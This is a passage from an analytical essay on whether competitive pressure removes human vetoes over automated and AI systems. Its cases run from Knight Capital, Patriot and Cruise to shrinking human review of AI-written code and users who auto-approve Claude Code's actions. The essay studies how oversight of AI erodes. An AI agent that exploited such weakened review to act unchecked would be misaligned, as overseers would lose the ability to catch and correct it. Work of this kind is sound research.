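where corrections and false vetoes are shares of all decisions. With the bird pictures, corrections exceeded false vetoes by 17 in every 100 decisions. With the hotel reviews, false vetoes exceeded corrections by 4. If a person accepts everything, as happens with some insurance claims and computer code ("How often people still refuse in software and insurance"), both terms are zero and the person adds nothing.

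A hotel review is either fake or genuine, so when the person and the machine disagree, one of them must be right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the machine would be right in about 69% of disagreements at the accuracies above. A person who overrode it every time they disagreed would lower the pair's accuracy to 55%. To improve on the machine, people would have to pick out the minority of disagreements in which they were right. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust themselves.

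These results suggest that vetoes will be hard to keep in a competitive market. A firm will be tempted to remove the person mainly from tasks that the machine does better, and those are the tasks where a veto reduced accuracy in these experiments. The better bail judges are an exception, because they knew how to use facts that the algorithm did not have.

### Newer systems and people who can learn

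Most of the AI systems in those experiments classified or predicted things and did not generate text or images. There were also signs that the result was changing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the same analysis found no overall gain or loss when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the experiments that also tested the AI system alone, the pair again did worse than whichever of the person or the AI system did better alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test models that developers have since replaced, and the researchers checked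 just 30 papers by hand at each stage. But it is a fairly independent confirmation, because the new studies hardly overlap with the old ones. Pairs did better when the person and the AI system handled different parts of the task, though other features of those experiments may explain this correlation.

However, laboratory experiments may understate how well people can perform. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. In the typical study, people made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice or feedback on whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback. People working with an AI system tended to outperform both the person alone and the system alone when there was feedback (*g* = 0.12), and to do worse than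 the better of the two when there was none (*g* = −0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero.

The contrast was larger when the AI system also explained its answers (*g* = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it). No study assigned feedback at random, so something else may have caused the difference. If feedback is the cause, experienced staff should do better than these experiments suggest in jobs where mistakes soon become obvious, such as buying stock for a car-parts retailer, where the buyer finds out whether a part sold. Bail decisions are different because the judge never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released.

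Trials in medicine also suggest that experts can fail to benefit from a language model that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. Physicians with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

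Better collaboration between people and AI systems can close much of this gap. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI system each made a diagnosis independently, and the system then listed where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the system's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The system alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians who used it. The trial therefore provides no evidence that clinicians improved on the system's diagnoses, though they may not have made them worse.

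Tests based on written cases favour the machine, because somebody has already examined the patient and decided what to write down. They remove the advantage of a doctor who would notice that a patient is hiding how much he drinks. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, where doctors held simulated consultations, AI assistance raised their adjusted accuracy from 62% to 75%. This shows how much the assistant helped the doctors, but to measure the value of a doctor's veto we would also need results from an AI system that ran the same consultations alone.

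### Chess with engines

Chess offers a longer record, because chess programs, known as engines, went from weaker than the best people to far stronger within a few decades. For a time, a person with an engine could beat an engine alone. In 2005, an online "freestyle" tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two amateurs running several engines on ordinary computers won, finishing ahead of grandmasters who had their own engines. Garry Kasparov, the champion whom Deep Blue had beaten in 1997, later wrote that teams of people and machines had dominated even the strongest computers there. He credited the amateurs' win to their skill at directing their engines to examine positions in great depth.

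The 2005 result is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. A tournament has few games, and the entrants differed in hardware and engines as well as in whether a person was involved. The result does fit the pattern in the experiments, because engines of the time still misjudged some kinds of position that a person could recognise.

Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move, is the closest thing to a continuing test. The international federation generally allows players to use engines, and most top-level games now end in draws. The margins can be tiny. According to KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final*, seven finalists played each other twice between August 2022 and June 2026, using shuffled starting positions, and the organisers still needed an extra tie-break.

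Draws between two people who both use engines are what we would expect if people now add very little to an engine, but they might also mean that each person contributed equally. A better test would pit a person with an engine against the same engine alone, with equal hardware and thinking time, over hundreds of games.

Even if that test showed that people add nothing, the result would not easily apply to a court or a company. In chess, both the person and the engine have access to the whole board, whereas the child protection workers did well because they had heard a report that was not available to the algorithm. Chess results can therefore show that an advantage in pure judgement may disappear as machines improve, but not how long people will keep an advantage that comes from having information the machine lacks. How long that advantage lasts depends on how much information organisations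 give to their AI systems.

Chess also has a single, fixed aim that is easy to score, whereas a child protection agency has to decide how many intrusive visits to innocent families are worth one prevented injury. If a machine is optimised for the wrong aim, human overrides may lead to better decisions that score worse on that aim.

Finally, chess has no tail losses, because the worst mistake loses only one game. Most experiments on people and AI also miss tail losses, for the same reason as the two-week trials at Zalando. A participant who makes 30 decisions will almost never encounter a rare disaster, so the results would not reflect the value of a person who reliably prevented such disasters.

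## Systems that act faster than a person can intervene

If competition removes human vetoes anywhere, we should expect it where waiting for approval means losing. A correspondence chess player has days to check an engine's move, but a stock trader who stops to check an order may miss the price. Trading, air defence and driverless taxis are good places to look, because serious accidents in each have led investigators to ask who could have stopped the system.

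### Why nobody approves single trades

Electronic trading firms do not have people approve orders one at a time. A broker's software splits a customer's order into many small ones and sends each to an exchange where someone is offering a good price. These offers can disappear within a few thousandths of a second. In the break-even condition from "Formal models of when a veto pays", waiting for approval would cost about as much as the order's entire profit, while blocking one bad order for a few hundred shares would usually save little.

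However, small losses add up quickly if a fault repeats them. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the morning in detail.

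### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The fault began with Power Peg, an old function in Knight's order router, the program that sent orders to exchanges. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it once its small orders added up to what the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

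In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange retail investor programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening on 1 August, an internal system at Knight emailed staff 97 error messages containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

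When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening in an account for trades that the software could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The account also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the large positions had come from.

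The technology team searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time the orders stopped, at about 10:15, Knight had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short about $3.15 billion. A person approving one trade per second would have needed 46 days without a break to approve them all.

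Investors rescued Knight with $400 million within a week. GETCO, another trading firm, agreed to buy it that December, and the two combined as KCG Holdings in July 2013. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

### What could have stopped it

Knight's staff could have disconnected the router at any point that morning, but they had no instructions on when to do so. Their main monitoring tool produced no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so anyone watching had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures were wrong.

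A rough estimate suggests that stopping earlier would have prevented most of Knight's $460 million loss. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so at that rate the account would have passed its $2 million limit within the first second. Software that cut off trading when positions reached $100 million would have acted after about 41 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to positions, Knight would then have lost about $7 million. If a person had disconnected the router after five minutes, the loss would have been about $51 million.

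Human approval would have helped most when the new code was installed. The SEC concluded that double-checking the installation could have identified the missed server and averted the event. A technician could have checked all eight servers in minutes, too short a delay for a rival to gain much. Competition may therefore rule out human approval of a system's individual decisions while still leaving time to approve changes to the system itself.

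Knight could also have stopped the trading automatically with methods it already used. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they exceeded their profit and loss limits, but the firm had not extended this protection to its router.

### Limits set in advance

Knight broke the market-access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, who had to comply from July 2011. Their systems must block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because the price or size is out of range or the order seems to be a duplicate.

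Under the rule, people set the limits and software applies them to each order before it leaves the firm, so nobody has to review individual orders. Zalando's staff steer their sales-event tool in much the same way. Limits can keep up with trading because people decide them beforehand, but they catch only the kinds of mistake that somebody anticipated.

Limits can also become a formality. The rule requires firms to review their controls regularly and their chief executives to certify them every year. Knight's compliance staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake. Eight senior employees had signed a report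 with a similar mistake, and all of them believed that the firm was complying.

The rule also protects people outside the firm, who have no control over how carefully a broker tests its software. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Some investors got better prices as a result, but others got worse ones, which was an external cost of Knight's mistake.

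### The five-second pause

Exchanges can stop trading for everyone at once. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. One firm was using an algorithm to sell about $4 billion of E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the firm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., while buyers became scarce.

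At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME exchange paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. According to CME Group (2010), the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and the price began to recover. The original seller's algorithm went on selling until 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on anyone finding and stopping it.

CME Group has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators also put the start of the rebound at the pause, in slides that the SEC (2010) published that month. This is only one event, though, and selling might have eased soon without the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that advisers to the regulators thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

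Five seconds is hardly enough time for anyone at the exchange to discuss whether to reopen. People exercised their judgment earlier, when they decided what price movement would trigger a pause and how long it would last.

A pause that protects one firm can make matters worse for others. The SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, described an example in their final findings, collected in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Many firms' trading systems paused automatically when prices fell quickly. Each firm had good reason to stop, and the pause gave its staff time to assess the risks. But the pauses also removed buyers from the market for individual shares, some of which then changed hands for a penny. A pause by the exchange, unlike a pause by one firm, stops buyers and sellers together.

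In electronic trading, people therefore now set limits in advance, approve changes to software and keep the power to disconnect a firm or halt a market, instead of vetoing individual orders. Competition ended human approval of individual orders but left the shutdown power in place, as we would expect from what each costs a firm. The law also played a part, because the market-access rule binds every broker.

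### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot air-defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which the crew orders each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless the crew stops it. A psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s describes it, in an account published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2017), as one of the first US weapons in combat that could use lethal force with little direct human oversight.

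The case for automatic operation rests on how little time there is to respond and how many people could die. A course presentation from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) gives flight times of three to seven minutes for two types of Iraqi missile. According to the presentation, failing to stop a missile might kill thousands, while firing at a friendly aircraft by mistake might kill fewer than ten. If the figures are 1,000 deaths and 10, firing minimises expected deaths whenever the chance that the target is a missile exceeds about 1%. If a missile would kill only ten people on average, the threshold rises to 50%. A crew expecting chemical weapons could therefore have good reason to fire at an object that was probably harmless.

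During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three crew members. In a third incident, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system had classified one of the two downed aircraft as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

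The board also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and with so many more friendly flights than missiles, even a very low error rate could be dangerous. If the software had misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones.

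Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which a crew might not have time to consider each target. The board found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Such training encourages automation bias and can make the crew's veto nominal even in semi-automatic operation, because a crew that trusts the system's classification will order the same launch the system would have made alone.

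More human control alone would not have been enough. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in earlier exercises, and a battery often had little information from other radars. Unlike the child protection workers in Colorado, a Patriot crew in 2003 might have had little to rely on except a misleading screen.

The board recommended better identification of aircraft, safe corridors for those returning to base, and more operator oversight and control of major actions. An Army briefing had already advised crews to operate the system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Official advice after the accidents was thus to give people more control, although it had been reduced to gain speed and a slower launch was still as dangerous as before. The Army had learned more about the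 harm a mistaken launch could do.

### US policy on autonomous weapons

US policy does not require a person to approve every shot. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows different amounts of control over different weapons. The directive also exempts some operator-supervised defences against fast or massed attacks from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, as long as they fire at objects, not people.

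On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the 2023 directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The department does not appear to have published a replacement, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to its policy. A week after the order, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a quick revision could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

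In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes the document, which is not public. The guidance expects a move from systems in which a human starts each action to systems in which AI starts it and a human monitors. It also warns that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

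This is almost exactly the pessimists' argument, and it comes from an organisation that might act on it. But it is a forecast, and the same guidance describes serious moral and legal problems with relying on AI alone. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

On 28 September, Hegseth signed a memo on defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and it sets a target of days or weeks for some technical approvals. The memo speeds up the approval of new equipment, the stage at which a second reviewer would have saved Knight, but leaves the rules on operating these defences unchanged. Some of the delay is surely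 waste, and the memo bars services from repeating a safety review unless something important has changed. But a check before deployment is often the last one a person can make without time pressure.

Two days later Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply such systems across the armed forces. He gave the changing pace of war as a reason, as The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports. ("AI developers that halted or withdrew their own systems" covers the department's dispute with Anthropic.)

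Congress may put the current standard into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would require appropriate levels of human judgment and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November 2026, when The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* called its future uncertain. Even if the bill passes, someone will have to decide what level of judgment is appropriate when an incoming missile leaves only three minutes to respond.

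### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless taxis also have to act before anyone can approve what they do. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision and made the car pull over, as Cruise had designed it to do after a minor accident. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles an hour.

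At that speed a car covers 20 feet in two seconds, so a remote worker had almost no chance of stopping it. Cruise's engineers had chosen a safe response in advance, as a broker chooses a trading limit, but they had not allowed for a person under the car.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, declaring the cars unsafe for public roads and accusing Cruise of misrepresenting their safety. The department said Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. Lawyers hired by Cruise found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In a November 2024 settlement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report about the crash.

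General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was the main competitor and kept its permits. When a Waymo car's software is uncertain about something, such as whether a lane is closed, it can send a question to a remote worker. The worker answers or suggests a route, but the software keeps driving and can reject the suggestion, which reverses the usual arrangement of a machine advising and a person deciding. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

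Cruise, like Waymo, used remote workers. Its chief executive said in 2023 that they were assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time, so having people involved doesn't by itself explain why the two companies fared differently.

Waymo's software could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but its cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm. When a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 disabled thousands of lights at once, the requests arrived faster than workers could answer them, and stalled cars blocked traffic. Waymo responded with an update to let the cars proceed more decisively during power cuts. It reduced the need for human confirmation because waiting had become a problem for the company, though the delays also held up other road users.

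People at both companies could still halt all service. Cruise grounded its whole US driverless fleet two days after losing its California permits, and Waymo suspended its San Francisco service during the power cut. In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion.

### Weak control, bad luck or concealment

Knight is the clearest example of a firm that lost its independence through weak control. Bad luck explains why a careless technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the code, but not why that mistake cost $460 million. The selection calculation treats ruin as a fixed yearly risk, but Knight could have reduced its risk at little cost.

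Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It made changes to prevent the same accident but did not look more broadly at whether it could stop erroneous orders. The later loss that brought Knight down was ruinous before anyone could have hidden it, so concealment played no part.

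However, good automatic limits would have saved Knight even if no person had been supervising its trading that day. The accident is therefore evidence that markets can punish poor control, but much weaker evidence that they reward human control.

Markets also don't reliably punish weak controls. In the same order, the SEC cites earlier cases against Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange over weaknesses in their systems or compliance, and both exchanges are still in business. Other brokers may have had controls as poor as Knight's and never had an accident, so we can't estimate how strongly the market selected against weak controls.

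Concealment is much harder to rule out as a factor in Cruise's case. The regulator objected both to the cars and to what the company had told it, and a frank account on the first day might have led to a shorter suspension. Waymo has also had failures, including a recall after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses, but it kept operating. The two companies differ in too many ways for us to tell whether Waymo survived because of better driving, more candour, more patient investors or better luck.

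The pressure on Cruise also came first from a public authority and only later from the market. Passengers might have kept using its cars, since the injured person was not a passenger. A regulator can penalise a company for harming outsiders by withdrawing its permits, but only if the regulator learns about the harm. A company that needs its permit to survive therefore has a reason to hide the worst part of the video.

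## How often people still refuse in software and insurance

Knight's accident took 45 minutes, but a human veto can also weaken over months in which nothing goes wrong. If reviewers are approving more and looking less closely, this should be visible in records of their ordinary work. Software companies and health insurers keep such records because a person often has to approve what a machine has produced.

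### A company that doubled its output

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague can read, comment on and refuse before anyone merges it into the main code. This is a human veto of the approval kind. Reviewing took fairly little time when people wrote all the code, because reading a change is usually faster than writing it. But AI coding agents can now write changes faster than anyone can read them.

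*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company with several hundred engineers through this change. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. The researchers collected 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers, dating from January 2024 to April 2026.

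The average active developer submitted 21.2 requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably doesn't explain the whole increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that AI use had multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

The company's total requests grew even more, to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each request got less human review on average, and AI tools took over much of the reviewing.

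| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

People were still reviewing more than before. If the 89% applies to early 2025, people reviewed 89 of every 100 requests at that time and missed 11. By April 2026, there were 310 requests for every 100 in early 2025, and people reviewed about 211 of them and missed about 99. People could therefore veto more than twice as many changes as before, but nine times as many received no human review.

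The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves without comment isn't necessarily careless, since they may have read a good change and had nothing to add, and reviewers approved half of all requests without comment even before the mandate. But the median request had grown from 35 lines to 61, which should have given careful reviewers more to comment on.

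Careful review was also slow. Among merged requests that received human comments, the slowest tenth took more than about 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with 63 hours before the surge. Late in the study, the company began approving some requests automatically after an AI review. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by having work bypass human reviewers, who had not become any faster.

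This resembles the story in which people lose control without anyone deciding they should. The chief technology officer asked for more output, not less review, but a reviewer who blocked a colleague's change reduced the number the company used to measure success.

### What flat revert rates can show

The reduced review had no obvious effect on quality. The share of requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were more likely to submit a bug fix in the two weeks after an AI-written change, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, by almost the same amount. The extra bug fixes therefore seem to reflect more work overall rather than more mistakes.

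These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Suppose 4% of requests contain a fault bad enough to justify a revert, and reviewers catch three-quarters of these. Then 1% of requests are merged with such a fault. If reviewers stopped checking and nothing replaced them, that share would rise to 4%, and we would expect far more reverts.

However, a flat rate doesn't show how carefully people are reviewing. The rate would also stay flat if AI reviewers were catching the faults that people used to catch, or if AI tools wrote better code. It would stay flat, too, if human reviewers had never caught many faults, in which case their veto was close to nominal in 2024 and the company lost little by weakening it.

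The merge rate is also a poor measure of human refusals. The share of unmerged requests rose from 9% to 15%, but developers can withdraw their own requests, for example when an agent's first attempt doesn't work. And when a company approves some requests automatically, a high merge rate doesn't show that people approved the changes.

Reverts also miss faults that take a long time to cause harm. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg, and the mistake caused no harm until 2012. Anyone who counted reverts over the next two weeks, or even two years, would have rated the change a success. Rare faults are just as hard to detect. A fault that occurs in one request in 100,000 would appear about twice in the whole dataset, too rarely to affect the revert rate. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss defects and incidents, and that they cannot rule out a decline in quality.

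### Review at other organisations

One company with unlimited AI tools and an ambitious target may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Throughout the study period, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

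This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests it comes from a small number of very productive people. Among "fleet operators", people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In projects that stayed active throughout, it fell only to about 40%, so part of the larger decline reflects a change in which projects were active.

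Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most requests to change code written with AI help received no explicit review before someone closed them. Developers who did not own the code they were changing got these requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The opposite happened when people wrote the code without AI, which is what we would expect from careful reviewers, who should be more cautious with strangers.

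On the other hand, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments than requests from people. Requests from all five were merged faster on average, perhaps because they were smaller and more focused. But comment counts can be misleading unless researchers exclude comments from automated reviewers, which wrote about half of all comments at the company He and colleagues studied.

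### When people are the slow step

A firm's incentive to weaken review depends on how much review limits its final output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares three generations of AI tools using data on more than 100,000 developers. Coding activity rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once developers also had agents they directed interactively, and by 180% with agents that work autonomously. But according to MIT Sloan, developers using the tools started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

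Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. To illustrate, suppose AI effort *A* and human effort *H* contribute equally to output *Y*, and all three start at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

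If AI effort rises by 180% and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by no more than 26%. But if people also contribute 10% more effort, the 24% increase becomes 36%.

The better the AI becomes, the more a firm can gain by getting more output from the same amount of human work, and skipping review is one way to do that. This supports the pessimists. But the human work also includes deciding what to build and finding customers, and the estimate doesn't separate these tasks from review. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four app marketplaces but no increase in total usage, so a company that dropped review to publish more apps might gain very little.

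Some projects stand to gain a great deal from skipping line-by-line review. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a set of tools for JavaScript programmers, to the programming language Rust. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, directed the work, and copies of Anthropic's Claude did most of it. He estimated that a small team would have needed a year to do it by hand. According to *The Rustification of Bun*, the job took 11 days, cost about $165,000 and produced more than a million lines of code.

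Sumner couldn't have read all the code. Even at ten hours a day for 11 days, he would have had to read about 150 lines a minute. Instead, he controlled the procedure. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how he divided the work among 64 copies of Claude and put each change through two adversarial reviews. The code came in at a peak of about 1,300 lines a minute, so the reviewers must have been AI systems too.

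Anthropic has used the new version in its coding agent, Claude Code, since June 2026, and Sumner wrote that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found signs of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that it is in use. But Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it has a reason to present the new version favourably. Translating a program also suits AI unusually well, because the old version shows what the new one should do.

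A rival that required a person to approve each line would have lost most of the time saved. If a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, a million lines would take 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person. But deciding whether to release the finished program needn't take nearly as long, and people at Anthropic could still have refused to release it.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

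Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. The 7% they refuse is still quite a lot. If a session includes 20 requests and each has an independent 7% chance of refusal, the user will refuse at least one in 77% of sessions.

The refusal rate is a poor measure of safety, though. Suppose one request in 1,000 would cause serious harm. Even if users refused every such request, only one refusal in 70 would prevent serious harm. The others would mostly be ordinary corrections, such as telling the agent to use a different file.

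Many users eventually stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions with its agents. New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%, as Blockchain News reports. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that the agent does before handing back to the user.)

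This may be a change in how users control the agent rather than a loss of control. A user who approves each action can stop the agent from editing the wrong file by refusing the request. With automatic approval, the user has to interrupt the agent to make the same correction. A user who stayed just as vigilant after switching would therefore approve fewer actions and interrupt more often.

More interruptions don't prove closer supervision, because some of them only replace refusals. We also can't add up the published figures to see whether people now stop the agent more or less often overall, because one is a share of requests, another of sessions and the third of turns. To compare how well people supervised the agent, we would need to know how many unwanted actions took effect under each arrangement.

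Growing trust in the agent may not explain all of the difference between new and experienced users. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been different from the start, or may give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. Anthropic also cautions in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reprinted by the Greek Courier, 2026) that, because manual approval is the default, part of the shift may come from users who prefer more independence and change the settings as they become familiar with what Claude can do.

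Interruption also works only if the user is watching and the harm is slow or reversible. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A programmer who leaves an agent alone for 45 minutes can still reject its code afterwards, but can't undo the deletion of the company's only copy of its customer records.

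### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

A programmer who lets an agent break a program usually has to help repair it. When a doctor wrongly signs a denial for an insurer, the patient is the one who may go without treatment, and the insurer may save money. We should therefore expect insurers to have less reason to keep a working veto over denials than software companies do over code.

The American insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to identify claims it might refuse to pay. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) recounts a 2023 ProPublica report that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), customers who sued Cigna alleged that one medical director had rejected 60,000 claims in a month.

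At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take doctors 100 hours in total, and one doctor could sign 60,000 in 20 hours. At five minutes each, that doctor's 60,000 denials for the month would have taken 5,000 hours. The plaintiffs argue that doctors could have worked this fast only by confirming the system's decisions in bulk.

Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

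Approving decisions in batches can be reasonable. Zalando's pricing managers approve thousands of prices at a time. If a health plan clearly doesn't cover a test for a given diagnosis, matching the two is clerical work. A doctor may add very little by looking at each claim, and it would make more sense for them to review the rule. But someone who signs a batch without reading it can't notice a patient for whom the rule is wrong. The plaintiffs also say that Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary.

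A federal court in California allowed the case to proceed in March 2025. *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed on 12 August, reduced the named plaintiffs to two. Later that month, both sides proposed in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that the plaintiffs ask by 29 October for permission to represent other customers, and that written arguments on that request continue until March 2027. Cigna had already handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, but the court had not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

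### The dispute over UnitedHealth's software

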